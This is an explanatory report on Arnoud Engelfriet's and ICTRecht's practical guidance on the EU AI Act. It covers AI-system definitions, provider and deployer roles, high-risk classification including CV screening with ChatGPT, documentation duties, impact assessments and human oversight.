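# Arnoud Engelfriet's practical guidance on complying with the EU AI Act

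## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what does the AI Act ask of organizations?

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch IT lawyer and computer scientist who writes and teaches about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He is chief knowledge officer of ICTRecht, a legal services firm in Amsterdam, and has written two books that explain the Act. The firm also publishes a good deal of unsigned guidance. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU first amended it in July 2026. It sets rules for organizations that develop AI systems and for those that use them at work, such as an employer whose software ranks job applicants.

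### Career and books

Engelfriet came to law from computing. According to FOSSBazaar's *Arnoud Engelfriet*, an old profile on an open-source software website, he was studying computer science in the early 1990s when he and his student federation ran into legal questions about IT that were new at the time. He chose IT law over programming and in 1999 became a patent attorney at Philips. In 2002 his boss there asked him what Linux was, and he became the company's expert on open source. He set up its open-source policy and ran a licensing team that reviewed more than 3,000 software packages. An organization starting on the AI Act has a similar task, since it has to find out what software it has and what conditions come with each piece.

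Engelfriet moved to ICTRecht in 2008, according to his WordCamp Netherlands speaker listing. According to the firm's profile, *Arnoud Engelfriet*, he leads its training arm, the ICTRecht Academy, where he started a course for AI compliance officers called CAICO, and he lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The Next Web's *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet* credits him with NDA Lynn, an AI program that reads non-disclosure agreements. Since 2007 he has blogged every working day about law and technology. The blog shares its name, Ius Mentis, with his Dutch-language website. IALS, a legal research institute in London, describes the website as a guide for lawyers and IT people, with "crash course" sections on the basic terms.

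The two books have different purposes. Engelfriet (2024) wrote *AI and algorithms* for lawyers, compliance officers and AI product managers, to turn legal and ethical norms into steps for designing, using and overseeing AI. The first edition came out in January 2024, five months before the EU adopted the Act, so it explained a text that was not yet final. Only one of its ten chapters is about the Act itself. Seven others each cover one requirement, such as human oversight, robustness or privacy, from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The edition of October 2025, co-written with Machiel Takens, looks more like a toolkit. The Dutch bookseller Wristers advertises it as including flowcharts for classifying risk, checklists for quality management and plans for monitoring a system after its release.

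Engelfriet (2024), in *The Annotated AI Act*, comments on the law provision by provision, with examples and cross-references. The current edition, also from October 2025, covers the Act's 113 articles in 450 pages. Wristers lists attorneys, judges, academics and compliance staff among its readers, and mentions that the commentary points out open issues. A product manager looking for immediate practical steps would start with the first book, while someone in a dispute over the wording of an article needs this one.

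A weakness of both current editions is that they predate the amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed these on 19 November 2025, a few weeks after the books appeared, and they became law in July 2026 as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Readers of the printed 2025 text have to check it against the amended Act, especially for deadlines.

Engelfriet's own statements on the Act are in his books, signed blog posts and interviews. The other sources come from the firm, ICTRecht, and include a Dutch factsheet (*De AI Act*), a cheat sheet that sorts systems by risk level, and a blog post on the amendments (*The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*, 2026). Engelfriet may have contributed to these, but none carries his name, so this report attributes their advice to ICTRecht.

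ICTRecht also sells advice and training on the Act. The factsheet ends with an invitation to contact the firm, the firm calls *AI and Algorithms* key study material for its CAICO course, and it published the 2025 editions of both books under its own imprint. This doesn't make the guidance wrong, but it gives the firm a reason to present the Act as demanding. ICTRecht is therefore slightly more credible when it tells readers that a duty does not apply to them than when it tells them they have work to do.

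### What the Act regulates

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended Article 1, which gives the Act two aims that can conflict. The Act is meant to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI across the EU's single market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The rules apply to AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce results such as forecasts, texts, images, advice or decisions. This requirement to infer excludes programs that only apply if-then rules a person wrote beforehand, as ICTRecht explains, while a program that derived its rules from data can fall under the Act.

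An organization's duties then depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", in the wording that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, except for personal, non-professional use. So a software house that sells a CV-screening tool under its own brand is the provider, and the employer who uses the tool is the deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six roles, including importer and distributor, but the first decision for most organizations is whether they are a provider or a deployer. A deployer that adapts a system to a new purpose can become a provider.

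What the Act asks depends next on the kind of system or use.

The European Commission lists eight practices that the Act banned from the start, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026: AI systems that can generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. The factsheet needs two corrections. It gives social scoring "by governments" as its example, but the final Act also bans the practice for private companies. It also says that asking for consent never helps, which is no longer true because the ban on intimate images applies only when the person hasn't consented.

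High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Law & More's *High-risk AI systems* describes two ways a system can fall into this category. It can be part of a product already covered by the EU product legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device or a lift, or it can be used in an area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or education. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before sale or use, and take responsibility for the result by attaching its name to the CE mark. The deployer must have competent people supervise the system and must watch for incidents. These duties start to apply in December 2027 for the Annex III uses and in August 2028 for the Annex I products.

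Article 50 sets out transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear that it is not human. Generated text, images and sound need a marking that software can detect, and a deepfake needs a label that viewers can see.

The last set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. These models have no single intended use to assess, so the Act mainly requires a provider to document how its model works, what went into its training and what its limits are. Companies building on the model need this information to meet their own duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Few organizations train models near that size, and most will deal with the rules on general-purpose models only as customers.

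### Why the pyramid is not quite right

People who explain the Act usually draw a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, then "limited risk" systems with only transparency duties, and at the bottom most systems, for which the Act requires almost nothing. In a review of the Commission's 2021 proposal, Meuwese and Wolswinkel, law professors at Leiden and Tilburg, predicted that the pyramid would survive the negotiations intact.

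ICTRecht's factsheet calls this picture "niet helemaal juist", not entirely right. A pyramid puts each system in one place, but the transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. It needs the conformity assessment, and because it talks to people, it must also tell applicants that they are dealing with a machine. If it runs on a large language model, the company behind that model has a third set of duties. An organization that used the pyramid to classify the chatbot would label it only as high-risk and miss the disclosure duty.

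Article 50 of the Act supports ICTRecht's position because it expressly provides that its transparency duties do not affect the high-risk requirements, which implies that a system can be subject to both. Organizations should therefore check every system for whether its use is banned, whether it is high-risk, whether it interacts with people or generates content, and whether it is built on a general-purpose model.

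The firm has not been fully consistent with its own criticism. The same factsheet's introduction uses the term "risicoladder" (risk ladder) for its classification of systems, and the cheat sheet numbers its risk levels. The criticism comes from ICTRecht, and no signed text shows that Engelfriet made it himself. Chapter 2 of the first *AI and Algorithms* had the conventional heading "Unacceptable, High, and Low Risk AI Systems".

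### Trust, and the price of it

The best source for Engelfriet's general view of the law is an interview, TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, which appeared after the Act entered into force. "You cannot really trust a machine," he said; trust can only go to the people who design and operate it. A vendor's assurance that its AI is trustworthy therefore means little by itself. The buyer needs to know who built the system, what they tested it for, and who in the buyer's own organization will notice when it goes wrong. Engelfriet's view also fits the Act, which places every duty on a person or an organization.

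Engelfriet says trustworthy AI has to be legal, technically robust and ethical. A robust system works reliably for the use its makers intended. An ethical system, among other things, does not perpetuate bias or cause physical harm. For the ethical part, organizations can use the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a ready-made questionnaire from the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, though Engelfriet warned that they will probably have to adapt it to their own needs.

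The three characteristics come from the guidelines, which appeared in 2019. TechTarget is wrong to report that the Act itself lays them down, and to trace the term to a first draft in 2019. The first draft, the European Commission's *Wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (2021), dates from April 2021. The difference matters to a compliance officer because the guidelines are voluntary, so a company can break them without breaking the Act. No article of the Act uses "legal, robust and ethical" as a test that a system must pass.

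Engelfriet did not expect the Act to "abort or cancel all kinds of AI innovations". He told the interviewer that compliance and innovation have always been somewhat at odds, and that development will be "slower than before" but a little safer for customers. The article gives regulatory sandboxes as an example of the room left for innovation. In a sandbox, a company can build and test a system away from the market, provided the system is not yet in production.

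The sandboxes have been slow to arrive. The original Act gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have one running, and the Digital Omnibus postponed that by a year, to 2 August 2027. ICTRecht nevertheless welcomes the new date as a "hard deadline", and adds that the Netherlands had not even designated a supervisory authority by late July 2026. A better argument for Engelfriet's view, made in the factsheet, is that research and development fall outside the Act until a system goes on the market or into service, so a company can do much of its experimenting without a sandbox.

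But neither of these helps once the product is ready to sell, which is when critics of the Act see the damage. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that the Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, will together make Europe miss the AI transformation altogether, and uses education as its example. The text of the Act partly supports this example. Annex III covers systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer the lessons that follow, which is a fair description of an adaptive AI tutor. A start-up selling one would need a conformity assessment before the first school could use it. A large publisher can afford that, but the start-up may decide to build something else or sell the tutor outside Europe, which is a different loss from the delay that Engelfriet concedes.

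Uncertainty adds to the cost. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes companies worn out by unclear obligations for a changing technology and by apparent conflicts between the Act and the GDPR. EU institutions have accepted part of this complaint. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission proposed the amendments partly to reduce the Act's burden, after national authorities and technical standards had fallen behind schedule. ICTRecht wrote in July 2026 that the standards were still unfinished.

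Silicon Continent's larger claim is a forecast that can't be confirmed yet, because the high-risk duties have not begun to apply. Engelfriet's answer, "slower, but a little safer", is probably about right for a company whose chatbot only needs a disclosure, and may even overstate the delay. But it is too optimistic for a small provider that has an Annex III product and no finished standard to follow.

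## Which systems are covered, and is the organization provider or deployer?

### The inventory

An organization can't work out its duties before it knows what software it has. There seems to be no freely available inventory list under Engelfriet's own name, so the best Dutch model is a guide that civil servants wrote for central government, *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen*. In it, van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues (2025) recommend recording eight things about each system: its name, its purpose, the work process it belongs to, the supplier, the risk class, the organization's role, the status, and whether it is in the government's algorithm register. A company can leave out the register entry.

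They also advise including every algorithm and every automated decision in the first list, even those that nobody in the organization calls AI, because the Act's definition may not match everyday usage. Much of the information is already in the GDPR register of data processing, application lists and software contracts. The purchasing department and the privacy officer usually know where to find the rest. The inventory can take several months.

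Two of the eight fields need more care than the guide gives them. The role field offers a choice between "developer" and "deployer", but the Act's term is "provider", which can also cover an organization that had a contractor build its tool. The purpose field should be two fields, one for what the supplier says the system is for and one for what staff do with it. The Act classifies systems largely by the supplier's stated purpose, and using a system for a different purpose can change the organization's role.

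### Is it an AI system?

The Act excludes some software, such as systems for purely military use or solely for scientific research. ICTRecht says open-source software is exempt unless it carries out a banned practice or serves a high-risk purpose. Van Ham and colleagues add an exception that ICTRecht leaves out. The transparency duties of Article 50 apply to an open-source chatbot as they do to any other.

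For everything else, the test in the ICTRecht factsheet is whether people wrote the decision rules or the software derived them. By this test, a payroll program that applies a tax table is not an AI system, but a fraud detector that learned its patterns from old cases is. The firm's cheat sheet, *AI Act*, has a looser version in which an AI system works out for itself what output to generate. That is closer to the Act's wording but less helpful, since a pocket calculator also produces output from input.

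A Dutch dispute shows how broadly the test for an AI system can be applied. The probation service uses a tool called OxRec to estimate the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, partly to advise judges. Its developers fitted a statistical model to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners using Cox regression, a technique from the 1970s for calculating patients' survival chances. In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec is a high-risk AI system. It reasoned that the model had learned the relation between risk factors and reoffending from labelled data, which is supervised machine learning. The inspectorate concluded that three other tools, which estimate the risk posed by male sex offenders, are not AI systems because people had devised their scoring rules.

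ICTRecht's test gives the same four answers. But Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, consider the inspectorate more certain than the law allows. In a model like OxRec, researchers choose the factors and how they relate to each other, and the algorithm only calculates the weights. A neural network might identify young suspects with many convictions as a separate risk group without researchers specifying it. On a strict reading of the Act, then, OxRec doesn't infer enough to be AI. However, the simple algorithm in many spam filters also only calculates weights, and computer scientists routinely call that machine learning.

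The authors also doubt whether the three cleared tools should have been cleared. Those tools are based on statistical research too, and the Act's exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for software such as database filters. If a researcher runs a regression and writes the result as a points table, it is hard to say whether the rule was made by a person or derived from the data, and ICTRecht's test doesn't resolve this.

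A broad reading of the definition of an AI system could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with consequences for credit scoring, medicine and education, but a narrow one would leave people without protection in criminal justice, which the Act explicitly lists as high-risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, the broad reading is the safer assumption, at least for Annex III uses. The Commission's guidelines on the definition lean toward it, and the chair of the Dutch data protection authority, the proposed supervisor for high-risk uses, has publicly given OxRec as an example of an AI system. An organization that ranks applicants with an old regression model should therefore not assume the model falls outside the Act because it's "only statistics".

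### Is it high-risk?

ICTRecht says readers don't have to judge for themselves whether a risk is "high", because the Act sets out fixed steps. Readers can now compare the firm's account of those steps with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was published on 19 May and is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by early December.

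The first step is to check Annex I, which lists product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. ICTRecht notes that a system may not be high-risk if the product rules let the manufacturer do the assessment internally. Manufacturers should be careful about relying on this exception because, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission interprets the assessment test broadly and would cover more systems than businesses may have assumed.

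Most systems are not in regulated products, so the next step is to check Annex III, whose exact wording determines whether they are high-risk. The annex names eight areas, but only the uses listed within each area count as high-risk. ICTRecht gives the example of AI for railway cybersecurity. Critical infrastructure, which includes railways, is one of the eight areas, but the annex covers only its physical safety, so the system is not high-risk.

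The European Commission agrees that a system used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the infrastructure entry in Annex III. That entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways. A reader of the factsheet could easily conclude that AI for the physical safety of a railway is high-risk under Annex III, when the place to check is Annex I, which includes rail legislation. The Commission also reads the entry more narrowly than ICTRecht does, so that it would apply only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

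Close reading also helps with credit scoring. Annex III covers the scoring of natural persons, so a system that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets, is not high-risk. But the draft's examples do not always follow its own principles. It requires a safety component to protect the infrastructure directly, yet it lists a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk. Operators with a borderline system should expect some of these examples to change.

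Article 6(3) makes four exceptions for uses on the list. They apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. ICTRecht presents these as situations where the provider can show there is no significant risk. The European Commission reads the article as having no separate risk test, so a provider whose system fits none of the exceptions can't argue that it is harmless, and a provider whose system fits one may rely on that exception even if some risk remains.

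The Commission reads all four exceptions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is already a judgement. A tool that looks up the relevant legal provisions for an official is preparatory, but one that recommends a decision in the case is not. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

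Only the provider can claim the exception. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. A buyer whose supplier relies on an exception can look up the registration there.

The last step is to check whether the system profiles people. If a system on the Annex III list does, it is always high-risk and the exceptions don't apply. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. ICTRecht applies this to software that sorts job applications by the relevance of the CV. The sorting is a form of profiling, so no exception is available, even though the supplier may call it preparatory because a recruiter still decides.

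The European Commission's draft supports that conclusion because sorting by relevance evaluates the applicants, and the Commission also states that scoring or ranking is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. But software that puts applications into folders by vacancy or date of receipt doesn't evaluate applicants and could still qualify as such a task, so ICTRecht's example shouldn't be generalized to all sorting.

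Profiling can also be easy to overlook. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether recruiters depart from the company's earlier hiring decisions. The third exception could cover this use, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling of the employer's own staff, and it makes the system high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes the relief that the exceptions offer employers as "limited", which is a fair description for recruitment software.

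### Provider or deployer?

An organization is clearly the deployer of most systems it buys, but its role is less certain for free tools that employees open in a browser, such as a translation site. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), an employer that merely tolerates such tools may lack the "authority" over the system that the definition of a deployer requires, but it is probably a deployer if the work depends on them. An inventory based on contracts will miss these tools.

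Article 25 can then turn the deployer into a provider, with the much heavier duties of that role. There are three ways this can happen:

- **Rebranding.** The organization puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Changed purpose.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

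All three situations in Article 25 involve a high-risk system, before or after the change. Freshfields gives the example of an employer that feeds its internal policies to ChatGPT so that it can answer employees' questions. If the employer only adds its own data and doesn't rebrand the assistant, it probably remains a deployer. If it launches the assistant under its own brand, it could be a provider. But answering questions about the holiday policy is not high-risk, so the employer would be a provider under the ordinary definition rather than Article 25, and would have few of the duties that make employers fear the role.

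### When HR makes ChatGPT screen CVs

ICTRecht warns that giving ChatGPT an extensive set of prompts and data so that it works as a CV-screening tool can be enough to make the HR department the provider of a high-risk system.

Suppose a department receives two hundred applications for one vacancy. It writes detailed instructions for ChatGPT, uploads the job description and the CVs of people it hired before, and has ChatGPT score every applicant from one to ten. A recruiter reads the twenty highest-scoring applications and decides whom to invite.

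ChatGPT is an AI system on any reading of the definition, and Annex I is irrelevant because no regulated product is involved. The recruitment entry in Annex III, as reproduced in Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". The scores evaluate people, so this is profiling and the exceptions don't apply. The recruiter's final decision doesn't change this. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one. ChatGPT certainly influences the decisions here, since nobody reads the other 180 applications.

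If ChatGPT was not a high-risk system before, the HR department becomes its provider under the third route in Article 25, because it has given the system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The department doesn't have to retrain the model or put a logo on it to become the provider. Strictly speaking, the provider is the employer, since an HR department is not normally a legal person, but ICTRecht's conclusion holds.

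Its warning refers to "extensive" prompting, but that condition is less certain because Article 25 refers to the system's purpose and sets no minimum amount of prompting. Freshfields mentions the possible case of an employer that simply uses a chatbot for recruitment when it was built for other purposes. A recruiter who once pastes a single CV into ChatGPT has hardly created a new system, but there is no clear line between that and a standing procedure with saved prompts. For an HR manager, whether the department regularly uses the tool to assess applicants is a better test than the number of prompts.

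Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose AI system would be high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as suitable for practically everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The factsheet doesn't cover this rule, which is stricter than ICTRecht's approach. ICTRecht considers it pointless to test general-purpose AI for high risk, and questions whether ChatGPT is a recruitment system just because it can assess a CV. Heuking's *AI ACT* (2025) took a similar starting point, with no fixed risk class for ChatGPT until someone uses it in a sensitive area.

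This could help the employer, because the third route applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If ChatGPT already was, the supplier is the provider and the employer remains a deployer, unless the employer rebrands the tool or substantially modifies it. The result would depend on the supplier's terms, manuals and advertising, so the HR department should keep copies of them. But the argument relies on a non-binding draft, and a supplier can defeat it by clearly excluding recruitment in all its materials. An employer that ignores such an exclusion is in the position ICTRecht describes.

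It is safer to buy a recruitment tool whose supplier accepts the provider's role, or to give ChatGPT a smaller task. Copying diplomas and dates from CVs into a table, without adding any score, could count as a narrow procedural task. Splitting the work into an extraction step and a ranking step would not help, because the Commission assesses linked components as one system, including AI agents that work together.

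### How vague is the threshold?

The main complaint about Article 25 comes from people who have to apply it. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), the compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues object that the Act describes "substantial modification" too vaguely. ICTRecht goes further and incorrectly states that the Act has no formal definition of the term. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects either compliance with the high-risk requirements or the intended purpose. The definition is of little use so far, because it depends on an assessment that hardly any provider could carry out while the standards were unfinished.

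Two companies in the article reached different conclusions about their role, although both build on other firms' language models with prompts and document retrieval, and neither retrains the model. An IT company that sells a chatbot platform under its own name accepted that it is the provider of an AI system, though not a high-risk one. Unique AI, a Swiss company that supplies AI agents to banks, took legal advice and regards itself in most cases as a distributor. Their arrangements differ in detail, but the differences probably don't justify different roles.

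As a rough guide, the Commission says that someone who modifies a general-purpose *model* becomes the provider of a model if the modification takes at least a third of the computing power used for the original training. Endal and colleagues object that a change using far less computing power can also alter a model's behaviour and risks, and that a customer often can't find out how much the original training used. Writing prompts involves no training, so the HR department's prompts won't make the employer responsible for the model behind ChatGPT. But the threshold doesn't determine whether the employer is the provider of the screening *system*, and an employer who confuses the two questions could wrongly conclude that it isn't.

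There is no comparable figure for systems. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), these were still in development in June. The May draft only repeats the three routes and refers readers to the forthcoming guidelines.

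The vagueness matters more for an employer that buys a proper screening tool and then retrains it on its own hiring history than in the ChatGPT example, where the change of purpose is enough to make the organization a provider. That employer should ask the supplier beforehand which changes the conformity assessment covers, and include the answer in the contract.

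## What must be documented, supervised and disclosed?

An employer that buys a finished CV-screening tool has fairly few duties under the Act, but an employer that builds one with ChatGPT must compile the documentation required of a provider, which is far more work. No freely available text signed by Engelfriet seems to go through these duties, so the advice on them comes from ICTRecht's unsigned factsheet and blog posts.

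### The provider's file

The file has to show that a high-risk system meets Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, starting with risk management. The provider works out what harm the system could do in normal use and foreseeable misuse, takes measures against it, and repeats this for as long as the system is in use. For instance, a CV-screening tool might score people lower for a career gap, which would disadvantage parents who stayed at home.

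Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. That can require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally prohibits using. The Digital Omnibus allows their use under strict conditions. The provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and must delete them after correcting the bias. Deployers may now use the same exception but are not required to.

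The technical documentation describes how the system works, how the provider developed and tested it, and how people can supervise it. The provider must have it ready before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may supply it in a simplified form, and the Digital Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category.

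The system must also log events automatically, so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. Its instructions for deployers must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. Buyers should read these instructions before signing, because the Act will require their staff to follow them.

ICTRecht writes that the provider must then have the product "undergo" a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself, although "undergo" suggests an outside inspection. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own file against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Only biometric systems on the Annex III list can need an outside body. Because the CE marking on a recruitment tool is based on the provider's own assessment, a buyer should also ask for the test results.

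Products under Annex I go through the assessment in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards, the official European technical norms. Under the Digital Omnibus, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The option is of little use until these are finished. Machinery is an exception, although the factsheet still gives production machines as an example of an Annex I product. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the annex where the Act itself hardly applies, and the machinery regulation will get its own AI requirements instead.

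ICTRecht goes too far when it adds that the CE marking implies unlimited liability if the system does not meet the requirements. The Act makes the provider responsible for compliance but has no rule on compensation, so a customer or job applicant who wants damages has to rely on contract law, product liability or some other ground.

### The deployer's list

Besides the supervision and incident monitoring that ICTRecht lists, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, make sure its input data suit the system's purpose, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. It must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authority.

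The factsheet leaves out employers' duty to inform the employees concerned and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

According to *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on AI in the courts, the Act requires supervisors to have competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who knows the tool well but must ask a manager before departing from its ranking does not meet that standard.

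### What a builder needs from its model supplier

Many providers of high-risk systems build on a language model that somebody else trained. The model's supplier must give them general documentation, but they need more than that. For example, a general warning that the model makes mistakes won't help a provider estimate how often it will misread a CV. Many open-source models are exempt from even this documentation requirement.

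The builder should therefore use Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus explicitly added AI models to this provision. Free open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models, but a small company would probably struggle to get a signature from the developer of a model it downloaded for free. With a commercial supplier, a sensible agreement covers known failures, access for testing, notice before the model changes, and how the model marks its output.

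An HR department that turns ChatGPT into a screening tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to document it. The original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. Under the Digital Omnibus, that duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The employer probably couldn't complete its documentation without that help.

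### DPIA and FRIA

Some organizations must also assess the consequences for people before they start using an AI system. The GDPR has the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for this, and the AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any organization responsible for processing personal data that is likely to pose a high risk | Public bodies, private parties that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
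| For what | Risky data processing, with or without AI | High-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Contents | The processing, its necessity, the risks to people, and measures against them | The use, the groups it affects, possible harm, human oversight, and what happens if things go wrong |
| When | Before the processing starts | Before first use, with updates when something changes |
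| Authority | Consulted only if a high risk remains | Receives the results |

ICTRecht says that an ordinary company that wants to assess its staff with AI needs a DPIA but no FRIA. This is correct. Staff assessment is on the Annex III list, but the company isn't a public body, and the private uses that Freshfields lists as requiring a FRIA are credit scoring and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector* adds that when a company and a public body screen applicants with the same tool, only the public body needs a FRIA.

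A company that is exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is still using a high-risk system, so all the deployer's other duties apply. A private hospital or school may count as a provider of public services and therefore need a FRIA.

ICTRecht's comparison of what the two assessments cover is less reliable. The factsheet claims that a DPIA leaves open how the organization will deal with the risks it finds, but the GDPR requires a DPIA to include measures to address them, as the factsheet acknowledges a few lines earlier. It also claims that a FRIA must cover risks to society and the environment, but the only risks Article 27 requires it to cover are those of harm to the people and groups that the system is likely to affect. An organization may also assess wider issues, such as energy use, but its FRIA can be complete without them.

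An organization that has to do both a FRIA and a DPIA can save work, because the Digital Omnibus allows the FRIA to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include parts of it. *AI in the public sector* mentions the Omnibus but still describes the earlier rule, under which the FRIA supplemented the DPIA. The factsheet recommends using the FRIA as the overall analysis and fitting the privacy risks into it, which suits the new text better.

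ICTRecht suggests describing the system once and then listing everyone it affects, including people whose data it doesn't process. The organization then uses a checklist to cover each law's remaining requirements, analyses the risks under both laws together, and records one set of measures. ICTRecht is developing its own framework for this and offers help, but there are free alternatives. The Dutch government's IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms, was updated in February 2026 to match the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) compares the information that goes into the AI Act and GDPR assessments, as groundwork for an automated tool.

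### Human oversight

The usual way to keep people in charge is to have a human in the loop, a person who checks the decisions the AI drafts. ICTRecht accepts that this works in theory but warns that the check can easily become a formality. A recruiter who has agreed with the first fifty rankings has little reason to study the next one closely. ICTRecht says the reviewer needs the means to test the result and the power to overrule the AI, even if they do so regularly.

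The firm refers to research in which people quickly lost attention and began to follow the AI by default, known as automation bias, but it cites no study. The concern is common. Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act, thinks humans are "not great" at double-checking algorithmic outputs but can still give the people affected someone who listens (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) recalls a report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its model's answers lost their jobs because they had let AI do the grading. This opinion and anecdote don't show how often an employer's own recruiters will miss a bad ranking, but the employer could measure that by adding a few files with a known error to the ones they review.

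ICTRecht prefers a human on the loop, whom the system alerts when it crosses set limits or encounters an unusual case. The reviewer then sees ten difficult files instead of two hundred similar ones. The weakness is that the system has to identify the difficult files. If it marks down every applicant with a career gap with high confidence, it will not cross any limit and no reviewer will see those files.

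Article 14 allows for this design. As quoted in DATUREX's *Human oversight*, it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with measures in proportion to the risk. Nobody has to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. But supervisors must be able to follow how the system is working, disregard any result and stop the system. A person who sees only the cases that the system forwards can't do that properly. An organization that uses thresholds should also check other cases at random and let the supervisor intervene without being prompted.

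The GDPR is a bigger obstacle. Article 22, as quoted in SafeAIPro's *AI human oversight*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a recruiter looks only at applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off, everyone well below it is rejected without a person considering their case. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, treating the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it.

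ICTRecht says that such decisions are forbidden without explicit consent or a specific law. A third exception covers decisions necessary for a contract with the person. An employer with two hundred applicants would have trouble proving that necessity, and people who want a job are rarely free to refuse consent. ICTRecht's threshold model therefore suits decisions with little effect on people, such as sorting helpdesk questions. A person has to review each rejection, with enough time and information to disagree with the system.

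### Explaining a decision

People also have a right to an explanation of some decisions. Under Article 86, the deployer must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, whereas ICTRecht writes that the AI must be transparent about its reasons. The right covers Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

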